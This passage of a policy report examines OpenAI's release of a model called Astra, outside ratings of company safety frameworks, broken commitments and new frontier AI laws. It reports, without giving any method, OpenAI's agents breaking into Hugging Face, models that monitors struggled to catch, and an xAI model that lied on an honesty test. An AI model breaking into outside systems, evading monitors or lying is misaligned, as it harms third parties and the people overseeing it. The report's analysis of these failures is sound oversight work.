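OpenAI's preparation was weaker. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of this work before the final training run. OpenAI had defined Critical years earlier, but Stelling and colleagues found that it hadn't described in detail the safeguards a Critical model would need. It worked out many of them in August, when it had a valuable model to release. The safeguards may be good, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI based the standard for them on what it could meet in four weeks.

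The analysis step is also incomplete. OpenAI published dozens of test scores, but no estimate of how likely Astra is to contribute to any of the three disasters and no risk tolerance to compare it with. The final test was whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimise" the risk, and a reader can't tell from a 91.5% refusal rate whether they do. OpenAI could have published a range for the yearly chance of each disaster, with and without the safeguards.

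OpenAI also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged its own safeguards. Outside testers supplied some of the most worrying evidence, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it. But none of those testers appears to have had the power to delay the release. The AI Security Institute ran out of time to test how well monitors could catch Astra when it worked as an agent.

On 16 November, more than two months after the release, OpenAI announced that outside assessors would start working within the company. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Such assessors would have been most useful in August, when they could have questioned the safeguards before OpenAI's leaders approved them.

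### The planned rewrite of the framework

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, between the first warning about Astra and the final rating. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* notes that most of the existing framework dates from 2023. OpenAI had apparently not published the new version by early December. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May before these events, is a separate document.

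OpenAI has good reasons to rewrite the framework. It wants the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as release, and to account for the environments in which models work. The current version also has no level of hacking ability above Critical, so a model far more dangerous than Astra would get the same rating, and OpenAI would have no higher threshold at which it had to stop and reconsider.

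But a company that changes its rules while applying them can fit the rules to the model. OpenAI avoided the most obvious version of this problem by judging Astra under the existing definition. The risk is greater for later models because OpenAI has kept launching products in the meantime, including GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, according to OpenAI's *Safety* news page. The company should publish its new thresholds, including the limit on lost monitoring, before it tests the next frontier model. If it publishes them afterwards, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the test results influenced them.

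## How outside raters score the companies, and what the scores show

Working out what OpenAI did with Astra requires reading a long system card, a series of announcements and the results of outside tests. Few people have time to do this for every company, so ratings offer a shortcut. Two of the most detailed come from SaferAI, which scores the promises in companies' safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute, which grades a much wider range of evidence.

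### SaferAI's scores for written promises

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from the practices of high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 25% on a criterion if it partly addresses it and 100% if it leaves nothing to improve. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The criteria are grouped into four dimensions. Criteria within a dimension have different weights, but each dimension counts for a quarter of the overall score.

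| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
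| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice of all twelve | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

To get the last row, the researchers took the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion. G42 scored 90% for its committee of managers responsible for risk, for example, and NVIDIA scored 75% for building awareness of risk into daily work. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. (The paper's abstract gives 54%, but the four dimensions average 51%.)

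Some of these promises may have been easy to make, because a company with less capable models may never have to keep them. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

The scores measure distance from an ideal. SaferAI didn't score an airline or a nuclear operator this way, so nobody knows how a mature industry would score. Small differences between companies also mean little. If all the criteria counted equally, raising one from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to the overall score, so three such changes in judgement would close the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's governance score is 35% in the paper's table but 39% in its discussion, and the higher figure would put OpenAI level with Anthropic.

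G42's third place calls for particular caution because SaferAI helped write the company's framework. SaferAI discloses this and publishes its reasoning for every score, so readers can check for favouritism. Even if the scoring is fair, a framework is likely to do well when the organisation that set the criteria also helped draft it.

Anthropic's 34% score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. Anthropic has published five versions since then, the first of which dropped the general promise to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the newer scores are better for comparing companies today. The table is best read as a record of what companies had promised by late 2025.

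Older SaferAI scores aren't a good guide to progress either. In 2024 the organisation gave credit for system cards and research papers as well as frameworks. It stopped because companies vary widely in how much they publish, and because a paper may describe something a company did only once. The July 2025 round, covered in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), makes a fairer comparison because it already used 65 criteria and scored only frameworks.

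### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The institute's July 2026 index covers nine companies. Institute staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, including test results, lawsuits and whistleblowing policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai also answered a survey. Seven experts then graded the companies in six domains. Each expert graded only some domains and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the domains to get an overall score, on a scale where a C is 2.0 and an A is 4.0.

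| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

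These grades come from the Future of Life Institute's scorecard. The full report lists OpenAI's overall grade as a C+ in one place, but OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ requires at least 2.3.

The overall grade can mislead a reader who mainly cares about severe risks. xAI did better than Z.ai on both risk assessment and safety frameworks but ranks two places below it. The main reason is the current harms domain, where Z.ai got a C− and xAI got an F after reports that xAI's Grok had generated sexual images of children on a large scale. That failure is grave, but it is weak evidence of which company is better prepared for a model that can attack a power grid.

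Differences near the bottom are also hard to interpret. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D− for safety frameworks without having published one, because reviewers gave some credit for their safety teams and for signing general commitments. DeepSeek had signed the same Chinese commitments and got an F.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta has risen from sixth to fourth since the previous edition, while xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Some of this movement may come from changes in the index. The institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and xAI didn't return the survey this time.

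The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C+ reflects agreement or an average of very different opinions. It does publish the evidence the experts saw, so readers can form their own view. Readers may also want to discount some indicators, such as whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. A company could reject that proposal and still manage its risks well.

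### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI scores Meta one point above Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch both score Google well above Meta, with AI Lab Watch giving Google 20% and Meta 5%.

Stelling and colleagues read only written commitments. Meta's framework gave more detail on how disasters might happen and on monitoring models after release, while Google's relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two raters also consider what companies test, research and disclose, and Google does more of all three. The institute gave Google a C+ for risk assessment and a B− for information sharing, and gave Meta a D+ for both.

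This explains most, but not all, of the disagreement. When the institute's experts graded the frameworks separately, they again put Google slightly ahead, with a C to Meta's C−. They read newer versions from April 2026 and had different priorities. They praised Google for linking its thresholds to RAND's security levels and criticised Meta for not disclosing its thresholds.

In SaferAI's table, Meta's and Google's scores for identification, analysis and treatment add up to the same total. Meta leads only because it scored 15% for governance and Google scored 11%. Neither rater therefore found a clear difference between the companies' written promises, but the institute found a large difference in their testing and disclosure.

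The institute takes its indicators for this domain from SaferAI and draws on SaferAI's evidence, although its own experts decide the grades. Agreement between the two raters about a framework is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they worked independently.

### What the raters can't see

Both raters depend mainly on what companies publish. SaferAI will give a low score to a company with strict internal rules if its framework is short, and a high score to a company that has a detailed framework but ignores it. Companies rarely disclose how much they spend on protecting their models' weights, so the Future of Life Institute couldn't assess that spending. It also had to assume that official reports were truthful.

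The raters also can't tell whether a safeguard works. SaferAI gives credit for a capability threshold even if the company has set it too high to catch a dangerous model. The institute considers safety benchmarks and public incidents, which are closer to measuring actual performance, but it can't attack a company's classifiers or inspect its sandboxes. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The ranking may still have been fair, since it covered how OpenAI tested its main public model, but readers couldn't have learned from it that the company's test environment was unsafe.

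Other ratings test the models directly. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, describes one from early December that found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Such tests can expose weaknesses that no document mentions, but they reveal much less about models a company uses only internally.

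### Whether companies keep their commitments

xAI is the clearest example of a company whose words and conduct differ. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, another name for a system card, although it had committed in its framework, then still a draft, to share test results. SaferAI gave the final version, from August, 75% for promising to publish information about risks, a score that only OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft matched. The method scores the promise, so the missing model card didn't count against xAI.

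About a week after that framework set a 50% limit on lying in the MASK honesty test, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied in 71.9% of cases. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes xAI's explanation that the model was meant for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant. The limit made no exception for coding models. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* also concludes that xAI violated its policy.

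The breach shows that xAI was willing to release a model that failed one of the few numerical tests in any framework. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the model is, because MASK has little to do with catastrophic loss of control.

Other cases are harder to judge because the rules are less precise. Gallagher describes two from February 2026 in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The article draws on work by the Midas Project, a watchdog that looks for broken commitments, but also includes the companies' replies.

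- OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for hacking. The watchdog argued that this rating required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI hadn't fully applied. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that can also work independently for long periods. It told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied with California's law.
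- Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, and its score on a reasoning benchmark was 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied, then that Google had done additional ones.

OpenAI's explanation is weak, because a company that finds its own safety rule ambiguous can follow the stricter reading until it clarifies the wording. Google may well have kept its promise, but it didn't publish the additional results, so outsiders can't check.

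Gallagher also points out that Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed document to comply with California's law. SaferAI scored the voluntary policy instead, so the highest score in its table is for promises that California probably can't enforce.

No study has produced a reliable rate of compliance with safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that outside assessments are still limited because most frameworks are recent, companies publish little and there are no standard external audits. A study of older voluntary commitments, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, found that companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-made content and worst on securing model weights, which matters far more for catastrophic risk.

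Researchers at UC Berkeley assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in April 2026, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). They measured the companies against recommended practices rather than the companies' own promises.

The known breaches are probably not a representative sample, because outsiders can only detect breaches that leave public evidence. xAI looks worst partly because it set a numerical limit and then published a score that exceeded it. A company with no known breaches may just have made vague promises.

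### How to read a company's rating

1. Check which document the rater used. The Future of Life Institute graded xAI's framework from August 2025, although xAI (2025) had published a newer one on 31 December. xAI (2026) then released another in June, after the institute had stopped collecting evidence.
2. Use the score that fits the question. For catastrophic misuse, the institute's grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks are more useful than its overall grade.
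3. Treat small gaps as ties. A point or two in SaferAI's table, or one step between letter grades, is too little to rank two companies.
4. Look for connections between the rater and the company, such as SaferAI's work for G42.
5. Pick a promise from the framework that has a number or a date in it, and compare it with the company's latest system card. If there is no such promise, a high score is evidence only that the company describes its process well.

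## Why the gaps persist

The ratings show two gaps. Among AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI promise, test and disclose far more than Mistral or DeepSeek. There is also a gap between the AI industry as a whole and older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The same explanation may not account for both.

SaferAI's figures give a rough measure of both. In the table, 100% stands for a framework that fully meets standards adapted from older industries.

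| Area | Median company | Best practice of all twelve | Median to best practice | Best practice to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 points | 25 points |
| Treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 points | 46 points |
| Identification | 16% | 47% | 31 points | 53 points |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% | 11 points | 72 points |

The median company could close 69% of its shortfall in governance (55 of 80 points) by copying its peers, but only 13% of its shortfall in risk analysis (11 of 83 points). The two shortfalls probably persist for different reasons.

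### Immature science

There is no agreed way to turn test results into a probability of harm. Most AI risk standards were also written before general-purpose models, for systems with a narrow purpose, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026). The paper sorts the field's problems into three kinds: those where researchers disagree about the science, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where companies haven't applied methods that everyone already accepts.

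The scores for risk analysis are all low and close together, which is consistent with unsettled science holding every company back. But unsettled science doesn't excuse the lack of stated risk tolerances, because stating one requires no measurement.

The gaps in governance look much more like failures to apply known methods. A company can hire internal auditors or set up a risk committee like G42's without a research breakthrough. Ziosi and colleagues can't independently confirm this interpretation, because they left governance out of their survey to keep it manageable, and several of them work at SaferAI.

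Older industries adopted these methods partly because regulators made them. The Federal Aviation Administration requires airlines to name an executive accountable for safety, and American rules require the largest banks to have a chief risk officer and a board risk committee. Until recently, no regulator had asked an AI company for anything similar. This explains much of the governance gap between AI and other industries, but not the gap between Anthropic and xAI, which have worked under the same American law.

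### Competition and shared limits

Companies say that they lose ground to rivals if they hold back alone. OpenAI made this argument in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), which proposed shared safety standards. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI said that pausing its most capable models in September had come "at a real competitive cost". The pause lasted less than two weeks, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber about five weeks after it ended, so the competitive harm can't have been crippling.

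OpenAI wants AI developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible place to start because Astra was much harder to monitor than its predecessor.

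OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure of the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower scores are better. Staff can easily calculate perplexity during training, without asking the model to do anything dangerous. But it measures general ability rather than danger, and two models with the same score can differ greatly in hacking skill after further training. Companies can also compare scores only if they all use the same text, divide it up in the same way and keep it out of the training data. Developers could use perplexity to decide when to stop and present their safeguards, but they would still need to test for particular dangers.

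Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. These are the hardest parts. A careful company gains little from a shared limit if it can't tell whether its rivals comply. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had called for common measurements and incident reporting, which would both make checking easier.

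Joint limits also carry legal risk. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging companies to cooperate on slowing down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the idea. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, arguing that this was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for one.

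Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration also dismissed their request for an exemption as an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that courts could weigh safety benefits against harm to competition at all, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public. In *4 Paths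 To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Antitrust law may discourage companies from agreeing to slow down together, but it doesn't stop a company from setting its own risk tolerance, giving an auditor real power or logging changes to its framework. Those steps cost little and needn't delay a launch, so competition is a weak excuse for leaving them out. It better explains vague promises to pause and weak security, because firm promises and strong security can slow a company down.

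Competition also doesn't explain why some companies lag in risk management. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete most closely and have the best grades for risk assessment. Companies with less advanced models may feel more pressure to catch up, but nobody has measured this. Airlines also compete hard, but safety regulators stop them from skipping maintenance to gain an advantage.

Companies seem to influence one another. OpenAI borrowed criteria for choosing risks from Meta, and its disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents of its own. Stelling and colleagues note that when one company adopts a measure, its rivals find it harder to call it impractical. They also cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

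Companies can also weaken each other's standards. Google made its safeguards depend partly on what other developers do, and Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause partly because rivals had made no such promise. These cases show that companies consider what their rivals do, but not how often one company weakens its standards because another did.

### What the laws require

A law could remove the disadvantage of being careful by requiring the same care from every developer. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

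| Law | Main companies covered | Duty to have a framework | Highest fine | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Those offering a model in the EU with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Signatories of the Code send the AI Office a framework with measurable risk levels, safeguards and named responsibilities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
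| California, SB 53 | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From 1 January 2027 |

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the law as modelled on those of California and New York. It adds a yearly audit of safety practices by an independent firm (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*), whereas California only requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors.

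The European rules are more demanding about content. Under the Code, a company must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and allow a safety margin. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

California mostly lets each company write its own rules and then holds the company to them. A company that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, which addresses the unexplained revisions that SaferAI criticised. However, Stelling and colleagues warn that what counts as violating a framework is legally unclear.

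The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, hundreds of times California's limit for a single violation. But the European Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August, so there has been little time for a case to finish.

California has moved faster. Its attorney general opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’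 in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the claims include public nuisance and deceptive safety statements.

Both kinds of claim are much older than SB 53 and don't depend on a company having broken its framework. If they succeed, general law may restrain developers more than the new statute does. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how California is implementing SB 53, argues that the state's choices could also affect other governments.

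Legal duties have probably improved the weakest documents. xAI published a new framework on 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's compliance document also goes further than its main framework in some areas, such as manipulation.

But the laws have also encouraged companies to make two sets of promises, one for legal compliance and one voluntary. OpenAI says its main framework includes practices that go beyond the law, while its compliance document applies only the parts relevant to specific legal duties. Anthropic's compliance document is less detailed than its voluntary policy. A company that can be fined for breaking its compliance document has good reason to put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one. California could reduce this incentive by asking each company to list and explain every difference between the two.

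None of these laws requires a regulator's approval before a company releases a model. An aircraft maker can't sell a new airliner for passenger service until a regulator has certified the design. This difference probably explains more of the gap between AI and aviation than companies' attitudes do.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control they agreed to: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them.

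In early December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place.
- Also by 31 January, aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

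The first two are firmer than the third, because the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that companies "will aim to" have the committee meet. Stan adds that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

The accord is good evidence that a lack of scientific knowledge didn't cause the governance gap. Most frameworks in the SaferAI study gave internal audit no role, and now six of the largest developers have promised an internal checking team within about three months. They could have done this years ago. A series of break-ins by their own models, followed by pressure from the White House, prompted the change.

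The accord does less for risk analysis, because none of its four layers limits how much risk a company may accept. The minimum standards are also internal, so an auditor could end up checking each company against rules the company wrote. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and they should start by writing a short list of things every auditor must examine, such as whether monitors cover all internal use. A shared list would also let outsiders compare the results.

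### Money, beliefs and home country

The companies with the lowest grades have little in common. The table describes each one as of early December 2026, except for the entries on Alibaba's and Z.ai's frameworks, which date from July.

| Company | Home | Size or backing | Among the first Seoul signatories | Public framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | United States | Part of SpaceX | Yes | Yes, latest version from June |
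| Mistral | France | Smaller independent company | Yes | None apparent |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Part of one of China's largest technology groups | No | None |
| Z.ai | China | Smaller specialist company | Yes | None |
| DeepSeek | China | Smaller company backed by a hedge fund | No | Summary of a policy |

Lack of money can't explain the missing documents. Alibaba could easily pay for a framework, and Magic, a small American start-up, has published one. Testing is much more expensive, especially trials with hundreds of people. Lack of money may therefore help to explain why Mistral reports so few tests, but it doesn't explain xAI's D− for risk assessment.

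Some of the gaps are consistent with what companies and their leaders believe about the risks. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was publicly sceptical in 2024 of talk about human-level AI, and Cohere left risks out of its framework because it found the research on them weak. But Elon Musk has warned for more than a decade that AI could threaten humanity, and his company xAI broke one of the few numerical limits in any framework. Evidently, a leader's fear of AI is not enough unless staff have the time and authority to act on it.

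Signing a pledge doesn't predict much either, since DeepSeek has published more of a policy than Z.ai or Mistral, which both signed in Seoul.

A developer's home country matters more, although strict laws don't always lead to public documents. Mistral, for example, signed the EU's Code in 2025, but the Code requires public summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce risk.

China regulates AI heavily, but mainly to address other dangers. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Under a February 2024 technical standard for testing these chatbots, at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Few Western frameworks set such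 definite pass marks, and the EU and American laws don't require this kind of registration.

The standard mostly covers forbidden political content, discrimination, violations of privacy and similar harms. A model could pass and still escape its sandbox or help someone build a pathogen. China's internet regulator published guidance in 2025 that discusses catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but unlike the registration rules, the guidance doesn't bind companies. Chinese developers have also signed domestic safety commitments, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI have written a frontier risk framework that other developers could adopt voluntarily.

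Some people object that Western ratings favor companies that follow Western disclosure habits, and they are partly right. A Chinese company that gives its test results to a regulator but doesn't publish them gets the same grade as a company that runs no tests. Raters could separate "not disclosed" from "not done" and ask companies which results a regulator has seen.

However, disclosure to a Chinese regulator doesn't help a hospital in Brazil that downloads the model's weights, or anyone else the model might harm. The registration tests also leave out most of the dangers that the severe-risk ratings cover. Z.ai got a C− for current harms, which Chinese law covers closely, and an F for risk assessment. This suggests that developers do what their own regulator checks, though one company's grades are weak evidence.

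Companies can do more than national rules require. No Chinese law appears to have required Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek's new ethics committee. Like the American developers before them, both companies may have begun to take severe risks more seriously as their models approached the frontier.

### Discretion and audits

Companies also defend the gap with older industries as deliberate, arguing that AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule will soon be wrong. Good examples include Anthropic's abandoned threshold for self-copying and the ExploitBench test, which is now too easy for Astra. A law that had made either one the test of danger would now force companies to do pointless work.

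Auditors cannot verify commitments that leave decisions to a company's discretion. They can check whether a company tested a model every six months, but not whether it paused "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks may work better for helping companies improve their own practice than for helping outsiders hold them to account. Self-improvement is a reasonable purpose for a young company's internal policy, but a much less suitable one for a document that regulators and the public treat as a promise.

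Aviation regulators combine fixed rules with room for exceptions. If an aircraft design doesn't meet the letter of a rule, the manufacturer can still get approval by showing the regulator that other features make it equally safe, and the regulator records its reasons. AI developers could copy this now. A company would set a fixed rule for its next model, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, and could depart from it only if an outside reviewer agreed in writing that the alternative was at least as safe. An auditor would then always have either a number or a signed exception to check. The rule would expire after a year unless the company renewed it, so a bad one wouldn't last long.
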